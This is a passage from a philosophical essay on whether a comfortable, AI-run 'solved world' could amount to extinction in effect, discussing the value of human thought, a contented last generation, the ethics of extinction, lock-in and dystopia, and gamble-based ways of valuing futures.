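He illustrates the second step with a forklift truck. It makes sense to use one to load a lorry, but someone who has it lift the weights at the gym has missed the point, and a student who has an AI do her exercises makes the same mistake. His evidence for the third step is that children hated learning on screens during the COVID pandemic, even from human teachers.

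The first step is the one that matters for a solved world, and Kontorovich says he can't derive it from anything more basic. Koberda is uneasy about it, and asks why people should cultivate deep thought through mathematics if the AI has already explored every path, when much of the work is unpleasant and sometimes a waste of time. He would rather start from the claim that people must be able to understand and evaluate what machines do. This is a strong reason to keep thinking, and even a hedonist could accept it, because people who can't follow the machines can't tell when something has gone wrong. But it assumes that human thought is still needed for oversight, even if not for proving theorems, so it doesn't show that thinking would be worthwhile if nothing depended on it.

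Kontorovich's own claim does cover that case. He thinks a theorem has no value if it exists only in a data centre, just as a wonderful story would be wasted if nobody ever read it. Koberda qualifies this by noting that an unread theorem might still help an AI build something useful. Both could be right, because Kontorovich is talking about the value of understanding and Koberda is partly talking about the usefulness of results. In a solved world, machines would produce the useful results, but people would still have to do their own understanding.

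Kontorovich concedes that "Matrix-style brain plugs" might one day replace the hard work of training. His argument is therefore strong under shallow redundancy, where a student has to struggle with mathematics to learn to think well, as Nora has to practise to learn to play. Under deep redundancy, the ability to think well might keep its worth, but the struggle would no longer be the way to get it. The gym comparison would also fail, because nanobots could build the muscle.

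Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls a childhood experience that suggests what might still be missing. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that the cubes of two positive whole numbers never add up to the cube of another whole number, and that the same is true of every higher whole-number power. He began with cubes, not knowing that Euler had dealt with them more than two hundred years earlier, and wrote down the differences between successive ones. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, which in turn differ by 6. He found that for any power *n*, repeatedly taking differences leads to a row in which every number is *n*!, or 1 × 2 × … × *n*.

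Gowers failed to prove the theorem, and nobody needed his discovery about differences, but he says he learned a lot. Much of what he learned could in principle come from a brain plug. A boy in a solved world could know the rule about differences by bedtime, understand exactly why it holds, and feel as pleased as if he had found it. If we think he would still have missed something, it is presumably finding the rule himself, since he would have the knowledge and the pleasure. The boy could still choose to find things out for himself if he was willing not to look up the answer. Gowers didn't have to make that choice, because he thought the answer was still unknown.

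## A contented last generation, or a comfortable world that can never change

So far we have assumed that the people of a solved world, even if they have nothing useful to do, will have descendants and can change how they live. A comfortable humanity could lose either. Without descendants it would die out, which is comfortable extinction in the literal sense. If it could never change, it might go on for millions of years in the form it first settled into, an extreme case of the figurative sense.

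### How people might die out in comfort

Suppose that machines do the work in a rich and peaceful world, and that people gradually have fewer children. Nobody forces or tricks them. Some prefer their free time, some never meet the right partner, and others have their own good reasons. If women had 1.4 children each, every generation would be about two-thirds the size of the one before, and the population would fall from eight billion to ten thousand in about 34 generations, or roughly a thousand years. Eventually a few hundred old people live in a well-run town where machines cook and nurse, and the last of them dies content in her bed.

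This is less likely than the arithmetic suggests, because people would have a thousand years to change their minds, and if one small group kept having large families, its descendants would eventually outnumber everyone else. But the case is useful because it removes nearly everything that usually makes extinction terrible. Nobody suffers or dies early, and nobody violates anyone's rights.

### Whether a painless ending is a loss

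Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies the ethics of human extinction, distinguishes going extinct from being extinct, much as dying differs from being dead. Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct would be bad if it involved suffering or early deaths. People disagree about whether being extinct also matters, and Torres sorts their answers into three kinds.

On *equivalence views*, extinction is exactly as bad as the way it happens. The contented last generation is therefore no tragedy, because nobody is left to miss anything. The utilitarian Jan Narveson, who thinks we should make existing people happy but need not create new happy people, concludes that we have no duty to keep humanity going. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion from contractualism, on which an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. If extinction did nothing to living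 people against their will, nobody would have grounds to reject a principle that allowed it. Torres accepts an equivalence view, with some qualifications, and still thinks a violent extinction would be the worst possible catastrophe, because it would kill everyone.

On *further-loss views*, being extinct is bad as well as going extinct, because of what would otherwise have followed. Henry Sidgwick saw nothing obviously wrong with one person's celibacy, but he wrote in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the survivors of the first could rebuild and have a long history. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical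 Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, observes that billions of people will die, many of them horribly, whether or not humanity goes extinct. Extinction seems different because nobody survives them.

*Pro-extinctionist views* hold that extinction would be better than survival. David Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm, because every life contains pain, while a person who never exists suffers nothing and misses nothing. Benatar and most others who hold such views forbid killing, so the contented last generation is close to their ideal. Others reach the same conclusion by thinking about animals. Mogensen quotes the environmental philosopher Paul Taylor, who thought the rest of the living world would probably greet our departure with a hearty "Good riddance!"

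The first two views differ on whether a happy life that never begins is a loss. Equivalence theorists say that a loss must be a loss to somebody. But most of us think it would be bad to create a child who would only suffer, even though there is nobody to protect before she exists. If her misery counts against creating her, it is hard to see why another child's happiness shouldn't count in favour of creating that child. Equivalence theorists can answer that a miserable child would exist to complain if we created her, whereas a happy child we didn't create would never exist to complain. This is a good answer about whom we would wrong, but a weaker one about which world is better.

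Jeff McMahan calls the absence of a happy person an impersonal loss. It harms nobody, but the history of the world contains less of value than it could have. A critic might accept this but object that nobody knows how much less. Parfit wrote only that our descendants *might* make the future very good. The size of the loss also depends on the future the last generation gave up. If their descendants would have lived in comfort without directing anything, someone who thinks such lives are poor should regret their absence less.

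### Whether gains to the living could make up for it

If extinction is bad only because it prevents something valuable, then enough value elsewhere could in principle make up for it. In *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction*, Da Silva (2015) argues that this follows on most plausible ways of adding up well-being. He imagines a salesman from another galaxy who offers a pill that raises everyone alive to the highest possible level of flourishing but makes them infertile. The salesman will supply it only if everyone agrees to take it. They all agree, flourish, and die out. Da Silva compares this with futures in which people refuse the pill and humanity lasts a few hundred years, or thousands, before dying out anyway.

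Larry Temkin had used a similar case to support the opposite conclusion. In his case, a pill gives each of us 120 wonderful years but causes human extinction. He thinks it would be terrible to take it, even if everyone who ever lived were better off as a result. Da Silva suspects that many people would change their minds if the pill were good enough.

How good would it have to be? Suppose that every generation is the same size and that an ordinary good life is worth *w*. If the pill adds *g* to each life but prevents *k* later generations, then a person who judges by total well-being should take it only if

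g > k × w.

If a generation lasts 30 years, making up for 300 lost years would require each of us to gain as much well-being as ten good lives contain, and making up for a million years would require about 33,000 lives' worth. If we instead judge by the average well-being of everyone from now on, the pill only has to leave us better off than people would otherwise have been on average, however many of them there would have been. This makes extinction so easy to justify that it seems a better argument against using the average than for taking the pill.

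Da Silva concedes that human bodies and minds probably can't support enough bliss to outweigh millions of years of good lives, so he also imagines a pill that takes us beyond human limits. In another version, the salesman has only a diluted pill, which would make everyone's life as good as the best life anyone lives now. It would also make people infertile, so no later generation could benefit from the full-strength pill. Da Silva thinks we should refuse the diluted pill.

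The contented last generation is more like the people who take the diluted pill. By having no children, they gain quieter homes, more money and more free time, but these are worth far less than ten extra lifetimes. Da Silva's argument shows that an early extinction need not be the worse outcome, but on the total view it gives very little support to this generation's extinction.

He also appeals to the common thought that the last person's death would be no worse than the death just before it, although only the last one completes our extinction. But this doesn't show that extinction matters little. By the time only one old woman is left, humanity has already lost its future, because decades earlier the last people who could have had children didn't. Her death takes away no more of that future than the death before it.

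### Unfinished business and the need for successors

Some people regret extinction for reasons other than the loss of future happy lives. In the 1970s, Jonathan Bennett rejected the idea that we ought to create people to increase total happiness. He still thought it would be a great pity if humanity ended soon, because it would leave important business unfinished. Philosophers have found this idea hard to make precise, but such business might include a complete scientific theory of the universe or lasting peace.

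Bennett's argument gives no reason to prefer a larger population, since a few million people might finish humanity's business as well as a hundred billion. It also gives people no reason to continue once they have finished. But if people live on in comfort and lose interest in science and peace, they leave that business just as unfinished as if they had died out, so the argument applies to them too.

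Others think we should conserve humanity, as we might conserve an old language. Mogensen attributes this view to Johann Frick and to Cohen, whose defence of keeping existing valuable things came up in the argument about hardship. On this view, it matters whether our descendants remain recognisably like us. Mogensen mentions that we could instead ask whether they changed for good reasons. Billions of human minds copied onto computers might count as human survival by either test. A species that had lost interest in everything but comfort might fail the second test, even if its bodies were exactly like ours.

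In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler questions whether the last generation could be content at all. He takes a scenario from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everyone becomes infertile but nobody dies early. He expects many people would lose confidence in what they were doing. A slow search for a cancer cure would seem pointless if no patients would be alive to receive it, and Scheffler thinks even art and scholarship might lose much of their appeal. He concludes that many of our present projects depend on people living after us.

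People who *chose* to have no children might do better than those in the novel, because they presumably found projects that don't need successors. Nora could still run a choir whose youngest singer was sixty, though she would have no reason to train a new conductor. Wolf, in a commentary on Scheffler's lectures, thinks people facing the end could still find it worthwhile to care for one another. Scheffler also has to explain why so few of us mind that humanity will end eventually. If an end in a billion years doesn't spoil our projects, then they need some successors but not an endless line of them. His argument is therefore strong for anyone alive at the time of the last births, but it has little bearing on how long humanity should last.

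The contented last generation also raises a question about collective self-direction, because every couple decided freely how many children to have, but people never decided together that humanity should end. If they had discussed it for a century and agreed, they would at least have ended their history on purpose. A vote to continue would not have been enough, though, because somebody would still have had to have the children. The majority could have paid parents or made their lives easier, but if that had failed, they could have saved humanity only by taking away one of people's most personal freedoms, the choice of whether to have children.

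### Worlds that survive but cannot change

Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) counts some futures as existential catastrophes even though people survive in them. He defines technological maturity as having nearly the greatest productivity and control over nature that anyone could achieve. In *permanent stagnation*, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. A contented society that banned all further research for ever would be an example. In *flawed realisation*, humanity reaches technological maturity but uses it in a dismal way that nobody can put right. People whom machines kept comfortable but powerless for ever might belong here, depending on how bad one thinks the loss of agency is. Both conditions have to be permanent, so five hundred years of stagnation would be a great misfortune but not an existential catastrophe if people then recovered.

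Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, classifies catastrophes by what becomes fixed. There may be no humans, no civilisation, or a civilisation "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value", which he calls an unrecoverable dystopia. EA Forum's *Dystopia*, a wiki entry, explains how he divides dystopias by how many of their people want them:

- Nobody wants an *undesired* dystopia. In Scott Alexander's example, everyone gives themselves painful electric shocks for eight hours a day, because everyone else must unite to kill anyone who stops.
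- Some people want an *enforced* dystopia and impose it on the rest, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.
- Most people want a *desired* dystopia, although it is bad.

The entry takes its example of a desired dystopia from Bostrom. People hand over more and more of life to AI agents or to digital copies of themselves, which turn out not to be conscious. The resulting civilisation seems to be thriving, and its members insist that their lives are worth living, but none of them feels anything. Because nobody in it feels comfort, this world is closer to literal extinction than to a comfortable world, though an observer could mistake it for survival.

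A world of contented human beings fits Ord's definition less easily, since their happiness must be worth something. But what counts as a dystopia depends on one's moral theory, as the EA Forum entry notes. A classical utilitarian might apply the word to a world where everyone lived forever like the most privileged people in today's richest countries, because it would miss most of the happiness it could have had. Few people would ordinarily call that world a dystopia. It is clearer to say that a world can be good to live in but might still be a disaster if nothing better could ever follow it.

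William MacAskill compares society to molten glass in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). People can shape the glass while it is hot, but it may set in a beautiful or an ugly form, or shatter. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls three of the claims behind this comparison contentious: that society is fairly malleable now, that people can shape the values of the future, and that history tends to move from "early plasticity" to "later rigidity". The last claim certainly has counterexamples, such as slavery, which people accepted for thousands of years before most countries abolished it within about a century. But past regimes weakened partly because rulers died and soldiers disobeyed, and machines that enforced the same rules for ever might not die or disobey.

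Permanence matters even to someone who cares only about narrow welfare, because it prolongs every mistake. Suppose that a comfortable society contains a widespread kind of suffering that nobody recognises. If the society can't change and lasts a million years, that suffering lasts 5,000 times as long as it would if people corrected it after 200 years. For someone who values collective self-direction, lock-in is also a loss in itself, because one generation takes the power to decide from all later ones.

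One objection to opposing lock-in is that we want some things to be permanent, such as the abolition of slavery. But a person who opposes lock-in can still want some rules to be very hard to change, as long as people keep the power to change them. Germany's constitution, for instance, forbids any amendment that would end its protection of human dignity, but it also allows the Germans to adopt a new constitution. An opponent of lock-in has to accept that people may use this power badly and ruin a good society. Locking in a comfortable world would look more attractive if we could be sure it had no serious flaw, but very few people have ever had good enough grounds to be sure of that about their own society.

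### Who may call a wanted world bad

People regularly call the present world bad even though most people in it are comfortable, so it may be less arrogant than it seems to say the same of a future world whose people want it. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) lists moral outlooks on which today's world is already in the middle of a catastrophe. On most religious views, most people follow the wrong faith or none. Opponents of abortion see a catastrophe in the more than 70 million abortions a year, and cosmopolitans see one in the deaths of millions of children from preventable diseases. Most people don't live as if any of these outlooks were true. These views can't all be right, but it would be odd to rule them all out just because most people are comfortable.

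The critic has the strongest case when she can speak for others who are affected but whose wishes nobody counts. Tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year, and a society with digital minds might treat those minds no better. She also has a good case when the contented people would object if they knew more, or when somebody conditioned them not to object.

Her case is hardest when there are no hidden victims and the inhabitants are well informed. She then has to claim that their lives lack something valuable whether or not they want it, as Wolf does about Sisyphus. She may be right, but the inhabitants' disagreement should make her less confident. How much less depends on whether they would be dissatisfied if something were wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that future people could engineer themselves and their children to be highly satisfied with circumstances that are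 tragically mediocre. If they did, their contentment would be no evidence of how good their circumstances were, because they would have been content anyway.

Being right about a society doesn't entitle anyone to overrule the people who live in it. But people alive before a lock-in aren't outsiders, since they would be choosing a way of life for descendants who had no say and could not reject it later. They should at least listen to objections while these can still make a difference.

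### Common-sense utopia

Moorhouse and MacAskill also ask whether a very good world that people want could still miss most of what was possible. Their "common-sense utopia" has a hundred billion people at any one time, all wonderfully happy, living on Earth or beyond it as they choose. They can do nearly anything that doesn't hurt somebody else and can choose among many groups and cultures, and nobody has to suffer needlessly. Science and technology advance without endangering the world, and bargaining has replaced war. The Earth is a natural paradise, and animals and artificial beings suffer very little.

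This gives people much more individual agency than Huxley's World State does. But the description includes no right to vote, and it leaves open who makes the rules and whether people can change them. It could fit a thriving democracy or rule by something like the Culture's Minds. A reader who finds the world attractive may be assuming it is a democracy.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's own doubts are mostly about other things, including the size of the future population. If more happy lives make the world better, a galaxy full of them could be billions of times more valuable than a future confined to our solar system, but existing people wouldn't notice what was missing. They also worry that people might treat digital beings as property, or give them the vote and be outnumbered by them, and either could be a grave mistake on some moral views. People might also act on a false theory of well-being.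 Rich lives of friendship and achievement waste resources that could have produced more bliss if pleasure is all that matters, but if autonomy and growth also matter, a future of blissful beings without them could lose almost everything of value.

To explain how one flaw could do so much damage, they suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors instead of their sum. In their simple model, each factor is a random number between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth only about 0.03, while an exceptionally good one is worth about 0.48. Take a world that scores 0.9 for happiness, health, security and diversity, but 0.1 for autonomy. The average of the scores is 0.74, but their product is

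0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 ≈ 0.066.

Multiplying the factors builds in the strong assumption that a world with no autonomy would be worth nothing, however happy everyone was. This is the "athletic" view that Cohen criticised, on which being looked after can't make a life go well. A contented person with no autonomy still seems to have something good, so a model in which the factors partly make up for one another is probably closer to the truth. On that model, the comfortable world would be well short of the best but well above zero.

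The argument from size is strongest if value keeps rising in proportion to the number of good lives. Many people think that beyond some point, additional good lives add little. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that most theories with such a limit are demanding in other ways. For example, if a theory adds up good and bad things separately and limits how much the good can count, a vast civilisation could fall far short because a tiny fraction of it was bad. They accept that a common-sense utopia would be good enough on some theories, but consider those theories rather implausible. Someone who finds the common-sense utopia nearly ideal might reasonably take that judgement as evidence against the more demanding theories.

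### Measuring a comfortable world with a gamble

Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to define value, so that they can say how far a world falls short. One future is more than twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between the first and extinction is better than getting the second for certain. We can apply this test to the comfortable world without agency.

Let extinction score 0 and a freer world with more hardship score 100. Suppose Maya can have the comfortable world for certain, or take a gamble that leads to the freer world if it succeeds and to extinction if it fails. She would take the gamble if it had a 90% chance of success and refuse it at 10%. At 40% she doesn't mind which she gets, so the comfortable world is worth

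0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 = 40.

If Maya scores guaranteed comfort at 40, she should prefer a gamble with a 45% chance of success, which is worth 45, even though humanity would more likely than not die out.

Real choices would usually involve smaller risks. Suppose that the comfortable world is what will happen by default, and that people could improve their chances of a freer one by keeping control of their defences against engineered diseases, which machines would manage more safely. Each percentage point moved from the comfortable world to the freer one gains 0.6 points of value, and each point moved to extinction loses 0.4. Maya should therefore accept up to 1.5 points of extra extinction risk for every extra point of probability that the freer world comes about. The ratio changes quickly if one thinks better of the comfortable world:

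| Value of the comfortable world | Extra extinction risk worth accepting for a 10-point better chance of the freer world |
|---|---|
| 40 | 15 points |
| 80 | 2.5 points |
| 95 | About 0.5 points |

If keeping control raised the risk of extinction by three percentage points, Maya should favour keeping it, but someone who valued the comfortable world at 80 should narrowly oppose it.

Maya's score for extinction depends on what kind she has in mind. A failed defence against disease would kill people horribly, unlike the gentle decline of the contented last generation. If she scores a violent extinction at −20, her original gamble is worth only 40 − 12 = 28, and she would need a 50% chance of success to be indifferent. With eight billion people alive, each percentage point of that risk means 80 million expected deaths. A pro-extinctionist would reject the scale because she would put a painless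 extinction above both worlds.

The score also depends on both how good Maya thinks the comfortable world is and how she feels about risk. A more cautious person might demand an 80% chance of success even if she thought just as badly of life without agency. Who may take the gamble is a separate question. Maya might be entitled to risk her own life for freedom, but here she would be risking everyone's, including the lives of people who would rather be comfortable.

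Consulting several moral theories doesn't make it easier to settle on a number. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who divides her confidence equally among three theories. On a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1, the first theory values the common-sense utopia at 0.0001 and the other two value it at 0.8, for an average of about 0.53. But putting all three on the same scale assumes that the stakes are equal on each theory, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call an arbitrary choice. They compare a safe option, with a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia, with a risky one that has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. The risky option is far worse than extinction on that scale, but much better than the safe option on another way of comparing the theories.

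Finally, Maya's 40 is for a comfortable world that never changes. If its people could change it, and had an even chance of eventually reaching the freer world without risking extinction, she should value it at

0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 100 = 70.

Locking it in would cost 30 points, even if nobody who lived there noticed any difference on the day it happened.
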